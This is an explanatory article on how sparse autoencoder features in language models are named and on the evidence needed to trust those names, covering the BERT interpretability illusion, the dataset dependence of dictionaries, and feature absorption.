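# Checking learned features against text: when a sparse autoencoder feature deserves its name

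## Learned features, and what a name for one claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into thousands of simpler parts called features. The full set of features is called a dictionary. The training uses no labels, so people name the features afterwards, mostly by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. Typical names are "Golden Gate Bridge" and "legal terms and court case references". Researchers then rely on these names when they explain a model's behaviour, search it for signs of deception, or pick a feature to turn up or down. Whether they should rely on a name depends on the evidence for it, which is often thin.

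### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer computes its own list from those. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The residual stream, a running list that every layer reads and adds to, holds 512 numbers per token in the first model and 1,024 in the second. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers, and any list of activations contains more or less of it.

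In some layers each number is the output of a single neuron. These neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

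The usual explanation is superposition. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If most of the things a model represents are absent from most text, each can have its own direction, spread over many neurons, with only a little interference when two appear together. Every neuron then contributes to many unrelated directions.

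Superposition is a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues give a toy example in which a neuron becomes mixed without it. The example has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the right token in A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

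### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

If directions are the meaningful units, someone has to find them. An SAE supplies candidates because its training forces it to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large stock. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, lightly adapted, the encoder and decoder are

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

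Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation vector for one token, with $n$ entries. The encoder subtracts a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_d$ from $\mathbf{x}$, multiplies the result by the matrix $W_e$, and adds the bias $\mathbf{b}_e$. This gives $m$ numbers, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The resulting vector $\mathbf{f}$ lists the feature activations, so $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token. The decoder has one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ per feature, a vector with $n$ entries and unit length. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus $\mathbf{b}_d$. Usually $m$ is much larger than $n$.

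Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\Big).$$

$X$ is the set of activation vectors in the training data and $|X|$ is their number. The squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ measures the reconstruction error. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the feature activations on the token multiplied by $\lambda$. With more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector as a sum, and the penalty favours those with little total activation, which tend to have few active features.

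The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $\mathbf{d}_i$. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this instead by multiplying each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its direction. Newer designs limit the active features in other ways, such as keeping only the $k$ strongest on each token.

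The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on one with 4,096 features, for a layer of 512 neurons, and trained it on 8 billion activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues trained one with about 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of these features were active per token, and roughly 65% never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

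Neither formula measures meaning, so a dictionary that rebuilds activations from few units has a low loss whether or not anyone can say what a single unit is for. A feature also has an encoder half, which determines when it is active, and a decoder half, which determines what it contributes, and the two need not match. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A name based on the texts that activate a feature describes the encoder half.

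### Naming a feature from its top examples

To name a feature, a researcher runs a corpus through the model, records the feature's activation on every token, sorts the passages by their highest activation and reads the first ten or twenty. Whatever the passages share becomes the label. Google DeepMind (2024) illustrated the idea with a feature, captioned as apparently related to idioms, that was active on "hot" in "hot cakes", "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". Templeton and colleagues took their printed examples from the top 20 text inputs for each feature. On Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many dictionaries, a language model usually writes the label, and one common method shows that model 24 tokens around each maximum activation.

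Twenty passages are a very small sample. A feature that is active on 1% of the tokens in a 10-million-token corpus has 100,000 activations, and twenty is 0.02% of them.

Twenty examples are also a tiny fraction of a real feature's activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*. Neuronpedia labels one feature from the 9-billion-parameter model "terms related to dashboards and data management". It ran the feature over 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens in total, from the Pile, a large public text collection. It lists the feature as active on 1.295% of tokens, or about 40,700 activations, so twenty examples are 0.05% of them. For a feature of the newer Gemma 3 labeled "be helpful or clear", Neuronpedia used about 100 million tokens and lists the feature as active on 0.934% of them. Twenty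 examples are 0.002% of the resulting 939,000 or so activations.

Twenty examples make up a sizable share of a feature's activations only if the feature is rare. The feature that Neuronpedia labels "HTML table data", for instance, is active on 0.004% of 3.1 million tokens, or about 126 times, so twenty examples are about 16% of its activations.

A passage can contain several active tokens, so a reader sees somewhat more than twenty activations. But even if the dashboards feature were active on all 480 tokens in twenty 24-token windows, the reader would see only 1.2% of its activations.

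Where a sample comes from in a feature's activation range matters more than its size. If someone draws twenty activations at random and all twenty fit the label, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 86% of the feature's activations fit it, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. The twenty strongest activations don't support this inference, because weaker ones may look different. Searching a larger corpus makes the problem worse, because the top twenty then come from an even more extreme part of the range.

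Templeton and colleagues describe a Golden Gate Bridge feature whose strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The difference is mild here, but Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning until one looks at the lower activations, so they sampled evenly across the whole range. To label features automatically, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, similarly sort a feature's activations into 20 bins and draw 100 examples, with extra weight on the sparsely filled bins so that the rare strong activations still appear.

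### Specificity and sensitivity

Two proportions describe how well a label fits over a whole corpus. Specificity is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the named concept, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. Suppose, with invented counts, that the 1% feature from above has the label "idioms" and that someone has marked every token in the corpus that belongs to an idiom:

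| | Idiom | Not an idiom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Feature inactive | 140,000 | 9,760,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | 9,800,000 | 10,000,000 |

The feature's specificity is 60,000 out of 100,000, or 60%, and its sensitivity is 60,000 out of 200,000, or 30%. Idioms make up 2% of the tokens, so a feature that fired at random would have a specificity of 2%. This feature is clearly related to idioms, but it also fires on 40,000 unrelated tokens and misses most idioms. The top twenty examples could all be idioms despite these errors.

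(In medicine "specificity" means the share of absent cases that a test correctly leaves alone. Here that would be 9,760,000 out of 9,800,000, or 99.6%, and a feature firing on a random 1% of tokens would manage 99%. For rare concepts that figure is close to useless, and interpretability papers generally mean precision, as in the definition above.)

Reading a feature's activating examples cannot reveal its sensitivity, because those examples exclude the cases it misses. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes, but other features cover the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The name "apostrophes" accurately describes where that feature fires, but it would be wrong to take it to mean that the feature fires on every apostrophe. Similar gaps are common in large dictionaries, where a narrow feature for algebra may fire in place of a broader one for mathematics.

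In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often such gaps occur. They gave a language model 15 activating examples of a feature, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. Among 1,347 features of a Gemma 2 dictionary whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the new texts that did not activate the feature as indistinguishable from real activating examples. The judges did not know which texts were which, and they gave the same rating to 83% of the real activating examples. A filter had already removed most of the dictionary's features, including the rarest, so the 6% is not an estimate for the whole dictionary.

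### Four claims in one name

Someone who labels a feature "idioms" may mean any of four things: that the feature fires on idioms in the corpus they looked at; that it also does so in other text; that the match is better than a random direction or a random network would give; or that the model uses the feature when it handles idioms. Each claim needs different evidence, and some can be true of a feature when others are false.

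The claim that a feature fires on idioms in this corpus is about counts like those in the table. Testing it requires a sample from the whole range of activations and an independent way to identify idioms. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and rated selected activating examples alone as weak evidence, even for a plain description of a feature.

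Showing that the label holds elsewhere requires running the feature on a different kind of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) does this for "answerability" (whether a question has an answer the model can recognise), using varied question datasets, some built for the purpose.

The comparison with chance needs a control, because a direction with nothing learned in it may also yield twenty passages that seem to belong together. Language is regular, and readers are good at finding common threads. Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored random directions alongside their learned ones, and Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a model whose weights they had shuffled.

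Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention, because a dictionary trained on activations could pick up patterns in the text that play no part in the model's computation. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature from the residual stream, the prediction of "s", the token one would expect after an apostrophe, fell the most. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output.

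Showing that the model normally works through the feature takes more evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small counterexample, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A model's state has three numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so their outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. Copying A's value along the direction (1, 1, 0) into B changes B's state to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, the same as A's. The experiment appears to succeed, but the third number never changed. The edit took information from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and wrote it into the second, which is normally 0.

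### Which text, and held out from what

"The corpus" can mean the text that trained the model, the text that trained the dictionary, or the text that supplied the examples. Bricken and colleagues used the Pile for all three. They trained the model on 100 billion tokens, trained the dictionary on activations from 40 million contexts, and drew the displayed examples from a 100-million-token subset of the same training data. That is a reasonable design for a first demonstration, but a label that depends on some quirk of the Pile would still look correct.

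A dictionary can learn only the features that occur in its training text. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries on Llama-3.1's activations on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and gave a formula for this limit in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ per token and the training set holds $U$ independent tokens, the chance that the feature never occurs is $(1-p)^U$. For a one-in-a-million feature and a million tokens, this chance is 37%, and training repeatedly on the same tokens does not lower it. Real tokens are not independent, so the formula is only a guide.

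*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, found that dictionaries trained on the Pile could not reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", the pattern behind its refusals, from a few interpretable features. A dictionary for the same model trained on chat data did better. So if a dictionary lacks a "refusal" feature, that may reflect its training data more than the model.

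Held-out text is text that nobody used to train the dictionary, choose the feature or write its label. Unseen passages from the same corpus are the easiest to get. They can expose a label that fits only the few examples someone read, but not one that depends on patterns peculiar to that corpus. Testing for that requires a different corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reported that the apparent meaning of one neuron in the model BERT changed altogether when the corpus changed. A change of material can also strengthen a name. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also active on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary on text alone.

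The hardest grade is text written to make the label fail. For the idiom feature, a tester might describe a cook serving actual hot cakes and a carpenter hitting an actual nail, then add idioms that share no words with the top examples. If the feature fires on the carpenter sentence but not on the new idioms, it tracks certain words, and "idioms" is the wrong name for it. Ordinary corpora rarely contain enough such sentences, so a label can be checked against millions of tokens of natural text without being tested on a single one.

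## A BERT neuron that meant three things in three text collections

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, provides a well-known early case of a name that changed with the corpus. Tolga Bolukbasi and six colleagues at Google Research were looking for neurons with a readable meaning. They found plenty, but many of the meanings disappeared when they switched to different text, as they describe in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*.

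The main example is neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The researchers ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through the model and sorted them by how strongly they activated this neuron. The top questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" looked like a good name. When they ran 58,645 Wikipedia sentences through the same model, the top sentences for the same neuron described dated events, such as Everton's stadium talks on 16 June 2006 and an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

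### Neurons against random directions

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four corpora totaling 624,712 sentences: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia sentences (from a question-answering dataset called QNLI), a separate random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. BERT adds a marker token to the start of each sentence. They used the final layer's 768 numbers for this token as a summary of the whole sentence, and each number is one "neuron".

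They also drew random directions in the same 768-dimensional space. A sentence's score on a direction is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. A neuron is a direction with a single 1 and 767 zeros, so it is scored the same way.

Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences, which were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten drawn at random. They noted any pattern, such as a shared subject, a shared phrase or similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random.

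| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The annotators agreed on a pattern far more often in top-activating sentences than in random ones, which suggests they were not simply imagining the patterns. But they agreed just as often for random directions as for neurons. The patterns covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences. So a coherent top ten is no evidence that a neuron means more than a random direction.

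The bottom row matters for anyone who names features without a second reader. Readers found a pattern in 19 of the 58 individual readings of the 29 random sets (a third). Requiring two people to agree reduced the rate to 14%.

The patterns also depended on the text collection. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

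### Why there were patterns, and why they changed

They propose three causes, one of which is that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four collections a sentence came from, using the sentence's vector. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each corpus, and there is no particular reason for them to resemble each other.

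This explains why the patterns differ, but not why patterns appear at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute that to BERT placing similar sentences close together. If one question about song lyrics lies far out in some direction, its neighbours, which are also about song lyrics, probably do too. The top ten sentences in that direction then share a topic even if the direction doesn't represent any concept.

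To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared how similar the top ten were to each other with how similar each one was to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space. If the patterns come from neighbourhoods, the two sets of similarities should overlap more when annotators had found a pattern. The average overlap was 0.026 with a pattern and 0.010 without one, on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns come primarily from neighbourhoods. "Primarily" seems too strong, because both scores are close to zero and the difference was not significant at the 5% level in two of the four corpora taken alone.

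A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top activations. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top activations of 56 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations. These outliers don't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% of sentences, and even the most distant 10%.

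The remaining cause is that the six annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. Their averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

### Concepts that hold in one corpus or in all of them

A direction can still carry real information, and Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any sentence and moving that way, one finds more and more mathematics.
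- A *dataset-level* concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A *local* concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no straight path through the space leads to steadily more of them.

"Song titles" can't be a global concept for neuron 221, because the pattern did not appear in the other corpora. A reader with only the Quora list could not have known this.

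The researchers used word counts to look for global and dataset-level directions without relying on human readers. They counted the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in each corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, split it into five equal groups and checked whether each token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increases. Five frequencies can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of those are a steady rise or fall, so the chance rate in one corpus is 2/120, or 1.7%. If the corpora were unrelated, the chance rate for several at once would be 2/120 multiplied by itself once for each additional corpus.

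| Corpora in which the token's frequency changes steadily | Share of neuron–token pairs | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6% | 1.7% |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% | 0.03% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% | 0.0005% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.000008% |

The relevant comparison for the 1.9% in the last row is with chance, not with the 1.7% for a single corpus. There are about 700,000 neuron–token pairs, so 1.9% is more than 13,000 of them. Chance alone would produce less than one, so BERT does seem to have some global directions.

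They are a small minority, though, and a relationship found in one corpus is weak evidence for the same relationship in another. Of the pairs that change steadily in the novels, 27% also do so in QNLI (7.4 out of 27.0), only slightly more than the 22.7% for all pairs. When a token does change steadily in both, it moves the same way about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the two corpora do share something.

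The quotation mark changes steadily along 125 neurons, more than any other token, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was". These tokens may reflect grammar, style or sentence length more than the subjects that annotators wrote down.

### How much carries over to learned features

With only 25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern in three of six sets for neurons, two of six for random directions and one of six for random sentences, but six sets of each kind are too few to conclude much. It is also unclear how the average of 2.5 patterns per neuron was calculated. The published counts show 25 sets for 25 neurons, divided among the four corpora. That would mean one corpus per neuron, yet the average is supposed to cover all four.

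BERT is also an old and fairly small model, and the researchers looked at earlier layers only informally. A single vector for a whole sentence has to represent its topic, grammar and style, whereas SAE features are usually active on particular tokens.

The biggest difference is that these neurons are not learned features. They are the coordinates of a summary vector, and if the model spreads its concepts over many coordinates, as the superposition hypothesis has it, there is little reason to expect one coordinate to be more meaningful than a random direction. An SAE searches for directions that describe the activations sparsely, so its features could beat random directions where BERT's neurons did not. (The matching control for an SAE is a dictionary whose directions stay at random values.)

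An SAE feature can also be fully off, with an activation of zero. Sorting sentences by a BERT neuron's activation always produces a top ten, even in a corpus where the neuron responds to nothing in particular. A clean song-title feature would be zero throughout a novel with no songs in it, so its list would be empty and the reader could see that nothing in the novel activated it. This helps less with features active on 1% of all tokens, which will have a full top ten in almost any corpus.

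Learned features can still fail to carry over. The answerability features that Heindrich and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

### Whether a more varied corpus solves the problem

An obvious remedy is to take the examples from varied text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their method may avoid the illusion partly for this reason. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that each help to predict one particular word. For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts that activated it most strongly, out of 10,000 from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets of text such as code, books and academic writing. Each of the 50 sets of prompts they checked drew on at least two of these datasets, and the most common number was four.

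This is somewhat reassuring, but Neo and colleagues chose these neurons because each was tied to a single word, which makes consistent behaviour more likely. They acknowledge that a neuron whose strongest activations occur in only one kind of text could still be misleading.

The BERT study gives an idea of how often that could happen. Across all neurons and all pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other. Pooling those two corpora would have produced a top ten entirely from one of them, and the reader would have seen a single pattern. Reading a separate list for each corpus exposes the problem that pooling can hide. A change of language or script is a harder version of the same test.

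### Dictionaries trained on different text

BERT's neurons are already fixed when researchers choose a corpus to interpret them, so that choice can affect only the names the neurons get. With an SAE, the choice of training text also affects which features exist.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the refusal study by Kissane and colleagues, shows how large this effect can be. Its Pile and chat dictionaries each had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens at the same layer. The two looked similar by the usual measure, with each explaining about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and 74% to 75% on the other's.

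The gap appeared in how well each dictionary rebuilt the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to rebuild it better than one feature from the chat dictionary did. The training text mattered more than the version of the model. A dictionary trained on chat text with the base model, before its chat training, rebuilt the direction better than one trained on the Pile with the chat model.

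Kissane and colleagues also name the main features. In the chat dictionary, the most important one is active just before a refusal. A feature in the Pile dictionary seems to cover mentions of harm in general and is often active on words like "bomb". These names deserve less weight than the reconstruction results because they come from top-activating examples in about 4 million tokens of a single corpus, the chat data. The team trained only one dictionary per corpus, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

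Results from medical text are similar. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of clinical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, and had features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Adapting an existing dictionary may not have the same effect. In Jacob Drori's *Domain-specific SAEs*, fine-tuning a general dictionary on physics textbooks left the features very close to the originals. Reconstruction improved, apparently because all the features shifted slightly towards physics and not because new physics features appeared.

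In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), Seonglae Cho compared dictionaries for GPT-2 small that differed only in their training text, counting a feature as matched if the other dictionary had one with a similar enough decoder direction. Between the Pile and RedPajama, both large and varied collections, 29% of features matched. Between RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, only 6% did. When the text stayed the same and only the random starting weights changed, about 55% matched, so the choice of text made more difference than the random start. These figures are for one small model, and they are somewhat inflated because several features could match the same partner.

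Despite the low match rate, the dictionaries reconstructed activations reasonably well when Cho tested each one on the other corpora. Different sets of features can evidently add up to much the same activations. A label therefore belongs to a feature in one particular dictionary, and a dictionary trained on other text may have no feature that fits it.

Subject matter explains only part of the difference between the features learned from two corpora, because much smaller changes to the training text also alter features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) includes two dictionaries that started with identical weights but received their data in a different order. After 200 million activations, only 30% of the features in one had a near-identical direction in the other. The amount of text also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*,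 Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens of training and 29% after 50 million.

One way to avoid choosing a corpus is to have the model generate it. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on text that each model generated from an empty prompt. They also counted "fake features", which are active on more than 10% of random token sequences. In five of seven models, dictionaries trained on the model's own text had fewer fake features than dictionaries trained on web text. But in all five models where they compared the model's own text with the Pile, dictionaries trained on the Pile shared more features across two random starts. Cho and colleagues did not examine whether individual features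 were easier to name.

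## An Arabic-script feature checked against the whole corpus

A label belongs to one feature in one dictionary, so someone has to check it on that feature. The most thorough check covers every token on which the feature is active. Nobody could read them all, but a program can check them for a few concepts, most easily for writing systems. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues checked a feature of their one-layer model that is active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. They call it A/1/3450, meaning feature 3450 of dictionary 1 for model A.

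Even a label that names a script can be doubtful if it rests on only a few examples. Neuronpedia lists two labels for one feature of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "Hebrew text", and GPT-4o mini wrote "characters or symbols from non-Latin scripts, particularly Arabic letters". Counting the letters on which the feature is active, by script, would show which label is closer.

### A program that recognises the script

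Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps the characters of a script together in blocks. Bricken and colleagues used these blocks to build a computable stand-in for the concept, a score that a program can work out for any piece of text:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

Here $s$ is a string of text that ends at the token in question. The numerator is the probability of that string in Arabic-script text, and the denominator is its probability in the whole corpus. A positive score means the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the corpus as a whole.

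The formula is simpler for scripts because, by Bayes' rule, $P(s\mid\text{Arabic})$ equals $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)\,P(s)/P(\text{Arabic})$, so $P(s)$ cancels and the score is $\log\big(P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})\big)$. The researchers set $P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)$ to 1 if every character belongs to an Arabic block and to $10^{-10}$ if any character does not. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Using that share as $P(\text{Arabic})$ and natural logarithms, a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with any non-Arabic character about −16.4. Only tokens that hold part of a character can score in between, because the researchers estimated their scores from how often they occur in Arabic text. A feature may also respond to earlier text, so the researchers tried several starting points for the string and kept the highest score.

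The full ratio matters more for base64, a way of writing binary data with 64 characters (letters, digits, "+" and "/"). The word "that" is valid base64, but four random base64 characters would spell it only once in about 17 million (64⁴) tries. It is far more common in ordinary text, so the ratio correctly gives it a strongly negative score.

### What the counts show

| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Multiple of the base rate |
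|---|---|---|
| All training tokens | 0.13% | 1 |
| All tokens on which the feature is active | 81% | about 620 |
| Tokens on which it is barely active | 25% | about 190 |
| Tokens with an activation above 5 | 98% | about 750 |

The feature's specificity is 81%, roughly 620 times that of a feature firing at random. The label fits nearly all of the strong activations but only one in four of the weakest, so reading only one of these groups would give a misleading picture of its accuracy. Even the weakest activations fall on Arabic script about 190 times as often as chance would predict, so they are not simply noise.

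Some of the apparent errors arise because the stand-in counts spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. Bricken and colleagues found that the same problem seems to explain many of the apparent errors among the strong activations of their Hebrew feature. They also argue that weak activations matter less, because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain the model's predictions, but less reassuring for someone who wants an alarm whenever the feature is active at all.

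Specificity doesn't count the Arabic tokens that the feature misses. To measure both kinds of error together, the researchers calculated the correlation between the feature's activation and the stand-in over 40 million tokens, and got 0.74. For two rare signals that are either on or off, the square of the correlation is roughly specificity times sensitivity. If that were the case here, a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68% (0.74² / 0.81). The real activations vary in strength, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the feature misses a good deal of Arabic.

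The Hebrew feature's correlation is 0.55. By the same rough formula, its sensitivity would be only about 30% even if its specificity were perfect. The base64 feature's correlation is just 0.38, but the researchers attribute this mostly to the stand-in, which also scores highly on hexadecimal strings (digits and the letters A to F). A different feature responds to those strings.

A fourth feature, for DNA sequences, shows why someone still has to read the tokens where a feature and its stand-in program disagree. The program looks for unbroken runs of A, T, C and G, so it misses sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT". In a sample of the disagreements, the feature was marking a DNA sequence in all but two cases. A low correlation can therefore mean that the feature is poor, the program is poor, or the label is slightly off.

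These counts cover a very large number of tokens, all from the Pile, which also supplied the training text. They support the label "Arabic script" in that corpus, but they can't distinguish the script from the languages written in it, because the stand-in is based only on characters.

### Where the missing tokens went

In a random sample of text, A/1/3450 was inactive on five occurrences of "ال", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places. Other misses occur because the model's tokenizer often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens. A/1/3450 is typically active only on the second, while a different feature is active on the first. The Hebrew feature has a similar partner, which is active on the token that begins most Hebrew letters.

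Bricken and colleagues use the term *feature splitting* for the general pattern in which a concept with one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. Their 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, the 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. Of the three, one responds more to letters and another responds more to digits. The digits feature makes sense because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so the token after a single digit is unlikely to be another single digit.

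The researchers saw no pattern in the third base64 feature until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then found that it responded more strongly to base64 that encodes readable text. "Base64" would have been a correct but incomplete name for any of the three features.

Splitting is manageable if each narrower feature has a clear name. A general feature that remains in a large dictionary is harder to handle when it has exceptions that nobody would guess from its name. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*. They looked for it using the task of naming a word's first letter, where the right answer is always known.

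They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words, each paired with its first letter, then a new word to complete in the same way. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates words starting with that letter from the rest. They then looked for the dictionary feature closest to each probe. For S in one layer-3 dictionary, this was feature 6510, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. The F1 score combines specificity and sensitivity.

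Feature 6510 was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

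Removing feature 1085, the "short" feature, damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first took the S direction out of it, removing what remained had no significant effect. This feature was carrying the information that "short" starts with S.

### Why training produces absorption

The sparsity penalty is enough to explain this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The word "short" always has both, so its activation is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. A dictionary with a separate feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1, so the penalty is 2.

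Alternatively, the "short" feature could point along $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ and rebuild the activation by itself. The S feature's encoder then needs the weights $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$, which give 1 on other S words and 0 on "short", because $(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})=0$. The reconstruction is still perfect, but Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls from 2 to 1 if the decoder direction can grow in length. With directions of fixed length, absorption still lowers the penalty, to √2, or about 1.41.

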